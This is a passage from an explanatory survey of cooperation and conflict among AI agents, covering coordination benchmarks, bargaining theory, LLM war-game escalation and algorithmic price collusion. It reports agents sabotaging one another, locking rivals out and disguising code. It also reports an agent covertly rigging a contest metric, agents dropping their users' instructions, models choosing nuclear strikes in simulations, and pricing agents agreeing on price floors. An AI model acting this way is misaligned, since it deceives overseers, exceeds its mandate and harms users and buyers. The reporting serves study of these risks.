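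| Training partners | With an imitation person | With unfamiliar self-play agents | With untrained agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained agents with varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Agents at three levels of skill | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Three levels of skill and varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Practicing with less skilled partners mattered more than practicing with many partners. Training with four agents at three levels of skill led to a score of 8.4 with the imitation person, compared with 4.7 after training with 32 fully trained agents. Increasing the number from 32 to 128 raised the score only from 10.6 to 10.8.

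The researchers then had 114 people play with the agents. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other kind of agent, including those trained with an imitation person. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agents, though their preference over the imitation-trained agents was barely statistically significant. The result suggests that variety among training partners can replace human data in this game. But the comparison may overstate the advantage of fictitious co-play, because Strouse and colleagues built their imitation people from five recorded games per kitchen, while Carroll's team had about 16.

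### People with other ideas

Training with partners who vary in skill and convention doesn't prepare an agent for a partner who wants something different. *Fictitious co-play* agents all learn from the same fixed reward, and Strouse's team warned that the agents could be poor partners for people who approached the task differently. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person wanted to cook tomato soup, which was a valid order. The agent ignored the person's moves and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

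Later methods search for useful variety more deliberately. One, CoMeDi, looks for conventions that work badly with one another, because these are likely to be truly different. It also uses mixed play to stop agents from producing those bad scores by sabotage, as *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) explains. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi and three other agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner. This is encouraging, but the test used one kitchen and a small group, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045).

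Another approach is to have the agent adapt to its partner during play. *CooT* (2025) applies in-context learning, which Weis's agents used in the prisoner's dilemma, to coordination in Overcooked. An agent that can learn a partner's habits as they play has less need to have trained with similar partners. Communication could also help, as it did when Crandall's algorithm exchanged messages with people, but the players in these Overcooked experiments did not exchange messages.

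### Other-play in Hanabi

If a developer knows which choices are arbitrary, it can train an agent not to rely on them. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) explain the idea in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. A match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth.

Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1 point with its copy. Two separately trained agents choose the same one only a ninth of the time, so they average 0.11. *Other-play* trains the agent with a partner whose labels the experimenter has shuffled at random among options that are otherwise identical. In symbols, it looks for the strategies that maximise

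E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Here J is the expected reward when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂, φ is a random relabelling, and E is the average over all such relabellings. A relabelling can swap any of the nine identical levers but can't move the tenth, because no other lever gives a reward of 0.9. The agent therefore learns to pull the tenth lever, as does any other agent trained this way, so together they get 0.9 every time.

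The researchers applied this to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other hints about colours and numbers so that they can play cards in the right order and score up to 25 points. Hints leave a lot of room for private conventions. In one pair of self-play agents, a hint about a certain colour meant "discard your first card" to the sender and "play your second card" to the receiver.

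Hu's team shuffled the colours differently for each player during training. They also tried an extra task in which agents predicted whether a card was safe to play or discard. For each method they trained 12 agents, which differed in network design or random start, and paired them with one another.

| Training method | Average score with own copy | Average score with another agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
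| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play and prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods scored about 24 when agents played with copies of themselves, so that score did not predict which methods would work with another agent. Other-play recovered most of the points lost with other agents. The prediction task alone recovered slightly more, probably because it encouraged agents to act on what a hint literally revealed.

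Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with the best other-play agent and one with an established self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent.

That self-play agent came from an earlier project and had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random start. With people, it scored less than half as much. Separately trained agents that share a method and a network design are therefore a poor substitute for strangers. Hu and colleagues treat success with such agents as necessary for playing well with people, which leaves open whether it is sufficient.

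Other-play also assumes that the developer can list the arbitrary choices in advance, which is easy for card colours but hard for a business negotiation. The mathematical argument for other-play is strongest when both developers use it. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), other-play agents tend to settle on hinting at numbers, which shuffling the colours does not change. A partner used to colour hints may still misunderstand these hints.

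### Strangers with their own interests

The cooks and the Hanabi players shared a goal. When interests partly clash, an agent also has to work out whether a stranger will cooperate at all. DeepMind's Melting Pot tests this, and Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, describe its rules. Developers may train their agents in a game, such as Clean Up or Harvest, but not with the "background" players that will join them in the test. The first version had more than 80 test scenarios of three kinds:

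- In *resident* scenarios, the tested agents are the majority and a few strangers join them. These show whether the group's cooperation survives newcomers.
- In *visitor* scenarios, the tested agents are the minority and often have to recognise and follow the local conventions.
- In *universalisation* scenarios, every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that.

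Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on their own reward. A plausible reason is that the group-reward agents had only met partners who did their share. This finding qualifies the *SocialJax* results, where shared rewards greatly raised returns among agents that had trained together.

Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the tested agents. It leaves out the strangers' rewards, so an agent could score well by exploiting the strangers. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring how much the strangers earn and how evenly any harm or benefit is spread among them.

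In a later contest, a high rank among strangers was not good evidence of cooperation. The organisers tested agents from 23 teams in 51 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen. The winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular games. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated each entry's cooperative abilities from its results and from labels describing what each scenario required. The top entries were more likely to score highly where no cooperative ability was needed, while some lower-scoring entries seemed better at cooperating. These estimates depend on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues think need improvement.

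### The Concordia contest

Language-model agents faced a similar test in the Concordia contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The agents had to deal with other characters in five kinds of situation, including haggling over fruit, agreeing on a pub, deciding whether to join a strike and forming an alliance between two villages. Those characters included naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators.

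Twenty-five teams entered, all using the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Each team wrote the surrounding program that managed its agent's memory and reasoning. For the final tests, the organisers changed the time, the place, the number of players and many of the partners.

On a scale from 0 (worst possible result) to 1 (best), the agents averaged 0.426. Only five were clearly better than a standard "rational" agent that the organisers used for comparison. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed most from the comparison agent in their skill at persuasion. The weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

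Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the public practice scenarios than in the final. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been fitted too closely to the practice scenarios, which would make the low scores partly a result of how teams prepared. The contest used one small 2024 model and 14 final scenarios, so it can't show how well current models would do. But newer models also have trouble with strangers. In the mixed group in *OpenSocialJax*, Claude Opus 5.5 gave up the restraint it had shown among copies, and the Llama agent in the restaurant game lost heavily once its partners were GPT or Claude agents.

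### Partners that are too alike

Copies understand one another's habits, but they also make the same mistakes at the same time. In experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a computer game together. Eighteen of them each created a branch in the shared code and named it "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

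This similarity helps when agents' moves have to match, as in the ring-shaped kitchen, and hurts when agents need to spread out. Suppose 30 agents can each use one of two servers, and each server has room for 15. If every agent chooses by tossing a coin, about 28 get a place on average, compared with only 15 if they all reason their way to the same server.

Anthropic saw a severe version of this crowding when agents had to share a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place in the job queue 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The agents' similarity is probably only part of the cause, because each agent also gained by asking more often than the others. A mixed group of selfish agents might have jammed the queue too.

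In a social dilemma, similar agents can end up either cooperating or defecting together. The identical Q-learners described earlier came to cooperate because their moves always matched. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents agreed on a strategy and then all defected at once. Similarity can also help sellers match one another's prices without communicating. A mixed group might contain at least a few members that behave differently and keep the whole system from failing at once.

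Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and many will run on other companies' models. It still expects them to be more alike than people would be in the same situation.

### Sharing code

Copies don't automatically work well together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, with a forum and a shared code repository. It measured how many of the agents' proposed changes made it into the main version and how much agents worked on files written mostly by others.

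Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 coordinated poorly, and did worse as the groups grew. With 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five models, completed most of its changes while also working on shared files. The number of completed changes alone therefore does not show whether agents worked together or avoided each other.

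Telling the agents which teams to form, or putting one of them in charge, made little difference. The games were bad in every case, so better coordination didn't yet lead to better games.

Identical agents can divide up work when the task allows it. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to look for security flaws in 15 software projects and let them talk on a forum. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different types of flaw. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), while agents working alone found 21 using 6.5 million. However, about half of the group's finds were outside the areas the lone agents had been told to search, and inside those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. When one agent missed something, it didn't spoil another's work, which makes this task much easier than building a game together.

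### How a convention can spread through a population

Conventions can also form without joint training. By the fourth round of the restaurant game described earlier, four GPT agents and one Claude agent had settled on announcing the expensive dishes they ordered.

A convention could spread through a larger population in the following way. Suppose many agents meet in random pairs, and each picks the name A or B. If both pick the same name, they keep it. If they pick different names, the A user keeps A 60% of the time and the B user keeps B 50% of the time. After a mismatch, the pair contains 1.1 users of A on average, up from 1, so A gradually takes over.

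This happens even if each agent is equally likely to start with either name. A developer who checked only a single agent's first choice would find no preference, and so couldn't predict which convention the group would adopt.

A minority of stubborn agents, which always use B, could reverse the outcome. A loses 0.4 users on average in each mismatch with a stubborn agent, but gains only 0.1 in each mismatch with an ordinary B user. A therefore gains ground only if ordinary B users outnumber the stubborn agents by more than four to one. That is impossible once stubborn agents make up over a fifth of the group, so A dies out. Such agents could help developers replace a bad convention, but could also help an attacker replace a good one.

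Anthropic suggests a more open method, in which agents agree on practices and protocols in a central forum. In its view, the method's success depends on the agents' instructions and motives and on how readily the underlying model collaborates.

### Testing with varied partners

An agent's success with copies of itself is weak evidence that it will cooperate with people or with other developers' systems. Tests should therefore include models from other companies, older and less capable versions, and people who approach the task in their own way. Developers should keep some of these partners out of training, because an agent can learn to suit any partner it trains with. They should also report results separately for each kind of partner, since a good average may hide complete failure with one of them.

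In tests with people, it helps to record who gives way, because otherwise an agent that people have learned to work around will look cooperative. Where interests differ, the tests should also measure the partners' rewards.

Developers can settle some conventions in advance by publishing rules, as governments do with traffic laws. Where no such rule exists, training with varied partners or other-play may help, and it needn't make an agent worse at cooperating with its own copies. In Hanabi, other-play lowered scores in games with copies by only 0.04 points out of 25.

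Tests among copies are still necessary because a company may run thousands of copies at once. These tests should include a shared resource too small for all the agents to use at once. If too many try to use it, the developer can have each one wait a random interval before retrying, so that identical agents no longer act at the same moment.

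## How agents with incompatible goals escalate, and how they stop

Agents that need the same server can take turns, but some agents have goals that can't all be met. These agents may fight, even though fighting uses up resources they could have shared.

### Why a deal should exist

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole prize, and each suffers damage worth 15. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 15 = 35 to each on average. Any split that gives each more than 35 is better for both, so A's share can be anything between 35 and 65. The width of this range, 30, equals the total damage from fighting, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal.

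Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that deals both sides prefer to war exist under very broad conditions. He concluded that essentially two obstacles could stop rational states from reaching one. States may have private information that they gain by misrepresenting, or they may be unable to make a believable promise to keep the deal. He was writing about governments, but the argument applies to any two parties that can either bargain or fight.

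Private information can make both sides too optimistic about winning a fight. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 15. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 70 − 15 = 55 from fighting and won't settle for less. Together they demand 110, but there is only 100 to divide, so they can't agree on a deal. With these costs, no deal is acceptable to both once each side puts its own chances above 65%.

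The agents could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so the other has little reason to believe its claims (the problem with cheap talk).

Fights can also start when nobody is too optimistic. Suppose both sides know that the odds are even, but A doesn't know whether fighting would cost B 5 or 25. B will accept 45 in the first case and 25 in the second. If A offers 45, B always accepts and A keeps 55. If A offers 25, A keeps 75 when B's cost is high and has to fight when it is low, which is worth 35. When A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is high, the low offer earns

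0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 35 = 59

This is more than 55, so A makes the low offer and accepts a 40% risk of a fight. A has reasoned correctly, so better information would change its choice but greater intelligence wouldn't.

The other obstacle appears when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose the odds are even today, but A will win 80% of the time next year. B can fight now and get 35 on average. If B waits, a fight next year will be worth only 20 − 15 = 5 to B, so A could reopen any settlement and offer B little more than 5. Both would prefer a lasting 60–40 split to a fight today, but if nobody can hold A to that split, B does better by attacking now. An AI agent that is about to receive an upgrade could put its rivals in B's position.

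### What changes when the parties are machines

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies these ideas to future AI systems. It consists mostly of questions, including whether machines could overcome both obstacles by inspecting each other's inner workings, which would let them check a rival's strength and its promises. The agenda leaves open how agents could verify the parts that matter, and what happens if they can verify only some. It also cites an experiment in which people playing a war game went to war much more often when nobody could enforce their commitments.

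In one design that Clifton sketches, the agents first agree on a formula for a good joint result, then pursue that result and punish any agent that departs from it. This works only if they can agree on the formula.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Riché and colleagues point out that researchers usually test cooperation in games with a single cooperative outcome, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Many real disputes have several outcomes that someone could reasonably call cooperative.

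Suppose two agents, A and B, can carry out one of two joint projects. The first gives A 90 and B 40, and the second gives each 60. If they don't agree, each gets 20. A favours the first because its total is higher, and B favours the second because it is equal. If each treats the other's choice as defection and retaliates, both end up with 20, even though each was trying to cooperate by its own standard.

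In the experiments by Stastny's team, the usual methods for producing cooperation failed in this way. Agents that could follow more than one standard of fairness cooperated more. But an agent that accepts any reasonable standard is easy to exploit, because its partner can insist on whichever one benefits the partner most. If neither agent gives way, they end up in conflict again.

### Three copies and one program

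One of the experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 gave agents incompatible goals. The researchers set up three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each copy to rewrite the same Python program on a fourth machine in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs per model. They based the test on behaviour they had seen in real use.

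All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They used increasingly aggressive methods to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the machine and disguised their own code as another agent's.

The researchers sorted the runs by how they ended:

- *Force*: one agent locked the others out.
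- *Passivity*: all but one of the agents gave up.
- *Truce*: all the agents agreed on a resolution, which could mean standing down.
- *Not settled*: the conflict was still going when time ran out.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents reached truces when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. In many of these runs, the agents left written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

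The 98% figure measures only how the runs ended. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent first won by force and later restored the others' access. A company that owned the disputed server would have suffered the sabotage before the truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action faster.

Part of the conflict came from private information, since each agent knew only its own instructions. Unlike rival states, these agents had little to gain by hiding what they knew, so they could clear up the misunderstanding by talking. The program could still end up in only one language, however, which made the prize indivisible. Fearon gave less weight to indivisible prizes as a cause of war because the winner can usually compensate the loser with something else, but these agents had nothing obvious to offer.

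### The tournament

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 also resolved their conflict by agreeing to write the program in each language, compare how well the versions performed and keep the best one. The agents whose versions lost then gave up their claims to the program.

The contest wasn't neutral, because the agent assigned to the language Rust had privately looked for a measure that the others would accept but that Rust would probably win. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

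An agent can do better by accepting a biased contest than by fighting. Suppose three agents each value a prize at 100, each has a one-in-three chance of winning a fight, and each loses 15 by fighting, win or lose. A fight is then worth about 33 − 15 = 18 to each agent. If a contest involves almost no losses, any agent with more than about an 18% chance of winning it does better by entering, even if the rules favour another agent. The agent that proposes the rules can therefore bias them in its own favour, as long as the others each keep more than that chance.

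The users weren't part of the agreement, and the losing agents abandoned what their users had asked for. A user may have chosen a language because the company's staff know it, which a performance test wouldn't measure. The truce rate therefore measures how often the agents made peace, but not how often their users would have approved of the terms.

This was one company testing its own models on one task, and agents from different developers might reach fewer truces than these copies did. Even so, Mythos 5's record is good evidence that a capable model can stop a conflict without being forced to. It also shows that the model may do some damage before it tries to stop.

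### Language models in simulated wars

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a language model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. The agents could send messages and choose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations, running each combination ten times, and scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

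Every model escalated at the start, and none later de-escalated to a statistically significant degree. This happened even when no country had attacked another before the game began. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7% of its actions.

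All these models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues presented the results as an illustration of the risk, not a full evaluation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small Mistral model and showed how much such results depend on the prompt. Asking each agent to write down some thoughts about de-escalation before acting lowered the average score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making the model's choices less random also lowered the score, by up to 48%.

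Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model in one game can't support that conclusion. The game also didn't measure whether countries achieved their goals, so it couldn't show whether restraint left them open to exploitation.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In a later simulation, players did exploit their opponents' restraint. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

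At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. Threats rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

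GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory in turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the storyline. But the result fits the theory of repeated games, in which restraint loses its value when there are no later rounds.

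The rules explain much of the aggression. Each turn, territory generally went to the side that escalated more, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Fighting also destroyed forces on both sides, but territory decided the winner, and one side's gain was the other's loss. This removed most of the shared loss that makes a deal attractive. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to concede, or that they saw any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding would usually have lost them territory and gained them nothing.

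The rules can't explain why the models behaved so differently. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats in a game that lasted 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

### Many short dilemmas

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, tested single decisions in a much wider range of situations. They had GPT-5.1 turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each with the structure of a well-known two-player game. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. Fifteen models each played both sides without communicating.

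Overall, the models achieved the highest possible total payoff in 61% of cases. The table shows the results for five of the six games.

| Game | The players' problem | Average | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | each gains by defecting | 47% | 2–98% |
| Chicken | each wants the other to give way, but disaster follows if neither does | 77% | 36–92% |
| Battle of the Sexes | both want to make the same choice, but they prefer different ones | 47% | 23–68% |
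| Stag hunt | the best result requires both to take a risk | 57% | 20–85% |
| Coordination | both only need to make the same choice | 80% | 50–92% |

The Battle of the Sexes is the simplest dispute over which cooperative outcome to choose. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed in about a third of these scenarios. It cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas, so being willing to cooperate wasn't enough to settle whose preferred option to choose.

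The most surprising result came from Chicken, a game named after a contest in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Cobben and colleagues added text to the scenarios saying that the players had exchanged messages or signed a contract. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. A driver who expects the other to swerve does best by going straight, and the added text led both drivers to expect this. An enforced contract would have prevented the crashes, but the prompt only described a contract and nothing enforced it.

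A mediator that privately recommended an action to each player worked much better. Across all the games, it raised the share of best outcomes from 62% to about 93%. Unlike a general assurance of goodwill, it could tell one driver to swerve and the other to go straight.

### Does role-play predict conduct?

A model that launches missiles in a story may only be continuing the story dramatically. Cobben and colleagues found that wording changed the models' choices even when the game stayed the same. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories lowered the share of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Given only the payoffs and no story, models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. The models' written reasoning almost never showed them changing their behaviour because they had noticed a test, though a model could notice the test without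 writing that down.

Rivera and colleagues reasonably defend role-play by arguing that a military using such a model would also give it goals, a history and a list of options, so its real instructions might closely resemble the experiment's. The simulations are therefore useful for finding prompts and situations that lead to escalation, but the 95% rate of nuclear use in Payne's game is not a forecast, particularly since no people played the game for comparison.

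The experiment with the three programmers avoids much of this problem. The agents had an ordinary job and worked on real software, though on machines set up for the test. They still mistook one another for enemies, so the tendency to escalate doesn't depend on a war scenario.

### Making a failed bargain cheaper

Better information and enforceable promises won't prevent every fight. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer looked for a way to reduce the damage from the rest. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In their set-up, two owners send agents to play a game for them and can agree beforehand to change the agents' instructions. The change is *safe* if neither owner can end up worse off than under the original instructions, however the agents would have played.

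In the example with the prize of 100, the owners could agree that if talks fail, their agents will hold a random draw instead of a fight. The draw has the same even odds but costs each side only 1. The agents must bargain exactly as they would if a real fight were coming, so that they reach the same deals in the same cases. When talks fail, each owner then gets 49 on average instead of 35, with the same chance of winning the prize.

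Keeping the bargaining the same is the difficult part. If the agents act on the true cost of the draw, the range of A's possible share narrows from 35–65 to 49–51. The agents then have less reason to compromise, and talks may fail more often.

Replacing the fight with a draw that does little damage could also hurt one side. Suppose A would lose only 5 by fighting and B would lose 25, so that A could get anything from 45 to 75 in a deal. Once the draw replaces the fight, A can't expect more than 51. A should therefore refuse the change unless B's agent will still bargain as if it faced the more damaging fight.

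*Surrogate goals*, also part of Clifton's agenda, apply a similar idea to threats. An owner could train its agent to respond to a threat against a worthless file as it would to a threat against the customer database. Someone making threats could then demand the same payment by targeting the worthless file. If the agent refused to pay, the owner would lose nothing of value.

This only works if the other side can check that the agent really treats the file this way. Training also has to make the agent care about the file enough that threats don't return to the database, but not so much that it attracts more threats. Language models make this harder, because small changes in wording can alter how they play. There may also be several safe improvements that favour different owners, who then have to bargain over which to adopt.

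The Mythos 5 tournament resembled a safe improvement because it replaced sabotage with a less damaging contest. But it also changed each agent's chance of winning, and the agents' owners hadn't agreed to it.

### When an agent should stop and ask

None of the three programmers had the authority to settle their dispute. When something keeps undoing an agent's work, the agent should consider that another agent may have conflicting instructions. It should stop changing the disputed files, tell the other agents its instructions, and ask a person which instructions to follow.

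Asking a person takes time, but it can easily be worth the wait. In the example with three agents, a person who picked a language at random would give each agent the same one-in-three chance as an even fight. Waiting for that person is better than fighting unless the delay lowers an agent's utility by more than 15.

An agent that pauses alone may lose to the ones that continue. The platform should therefore let any agent request a freeze that stops all agents from changing the disputed resource. Developers need to decide in advance who can settle a dispute between users, because each agent's user may repeat the original instruction. They should also deny agents the power to lock one another out. Since an attacker could request freezes to block legitimate work, the platform should record who requests each freeze, and someone needs to be available to lift it quickly.

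Developers can test for escalation by giving agents incompatible tasks without warning them, both with and without a deadline. The tests should record how much damage the agents do before they stop, and whether they ask their users before making a deal. Developers should also check that training doesn't penalise an agent for pausing, because an agent rewarded only for finished work has a reason to keep fighting.

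## Cooperation among AI agents that harms others

A truce between agents ends the damage they do to each other, but it doesn't protect anyone else. Some groups of agents do the most harm to others when they cooperate well.

Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per item, and 100 buyers want one item each. If the sellers compete, they undercut one another until the price is barely above 10 and they make almost no profit. If they agree on a price of 18 and everyone still buys, each buyer pays about 8 more. That moves about 800 from the buyers to the sellers, or about 267 to each seller.

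If every buyer still buys at the higher price, the sellers gain exactly what the buyers lose, so a measure that adds up everyone's gains and losses would show no harm. Usually, though, some buyers stop buying. If 20 of them would pay at most 14, they gain 4 each when the price is 10 and buy nothing when it is 18. The sellers then gain 640 and the buyers lose 720, for a net loss of 80.

Keeping the price at 18 is cooperation in the sense used so far. A seller that charges slightly less gets all 100 buyers and earns nearly 800 instead of 267, so each seller that keeps the price at 18 gives up a gain for the sake of the group. Doing so can be worthwhile if the sellers compete repeatedly. If one price cut ends the agreement permanently, *n* sellers can sustain it when the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is about 67% for three sellers and 87.5% for eight.

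### Pricing algorithms that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether Q-learners would find such an arrangement by themselves. These learners extended the simple update rule shown earlier. They valued each price *a* separately for each situation *s*, which included recent prices, and they took later rounds into account:

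Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit from that round, α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. The last term is the best value the algorithm expects from the next situation, *s′*. This term lets the algorithm learn about retaliation. If rivals respond to a price cut with low prices, the next situation is worth less, so the estimate for the price cut falls.

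The algorithms usually settled somewhat below the price a monopolist would charge and well above the competitive price. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a period, and then prices gradually returned to their earlier level. Collusion weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four.

The algorithms took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, although prices started to rise much earlier. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need centuries to complete that many rounds, which made it doubtful that such algorithms would collude in a real market.

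### Language models that needed no training

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports experiments from December 2023 and January 2024 in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent received past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could not exchange messages, and neither was told that its rival was a program.

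The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profit. The second included the fact that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both, but they were much higher under the first, where total profits came close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first version also knew that lower prices sell more, since they said so when asked. A company could therefore raise its customers' prices by adding a harmless-looking sentence to its agent's instructions.

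To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish's team rewound the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that plans about avoiding price wars can raise prices, but they are probably only part of the explanation, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war.

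GPT-4 is long obsolete, but Fish and colleagues report in a 2026 revision that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning. Better reasoning did not lead the agents to competitive prices. They were working for the sellers, so their instructions gave them no reason to charge those prices.

### Agreed price floors

In a pricing game from August 2026, Anthropic gave three to eight selling agents the same wholesale cost and had each maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk over a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

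Anthropic also ran the game without any direct channel between the agents, and they still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public board of listings.

The version with private messages is the clearer case, because the agents stated their agreement in words. Anthropic doesn't report how many games it ran or how high the prices went. The price level matters for the silent version, because sellers with identical costs would also match one another's prices if they competed fully. In the example above, buyers would do well if all three sellers charged 10.01, but not if they all charged 18.

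### Is matching without an agreement collusion?

Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. Under that standard, the agents with the private channel colluded, but those that only watched a public board may not have. The law's caution is reasonable because shops normally look at rivals' prices and match them, and a ban on looking would also stop them from matching price cuts.

Many economists use a different test. Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if the sellers use rewards and punishments that make it worthwhile to keep prices high. They point to an older experiment in which learning algorithms restricted output and so raised prices. The effect was even larger when the algorithms had no memory and ignored the future. Such algorithms can't punish anyone, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy. A competitor with better software could take their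 customers, whereas undercutting a rival that punishes soon becomes unprofitable.

Fish's team use a broader definition, under which learning algorithms collude whenever they produce prices above the competitive level without a human having designed them to do so. This definition best matches the buyers' interests, since they lose 800 whether the sellers reached a price of 18 through messages, punishment or mistake. But the remedy depends on the cause, because blocking messages may stop an explicit agreement but won't stop sellers from punishing price cuts they can see.

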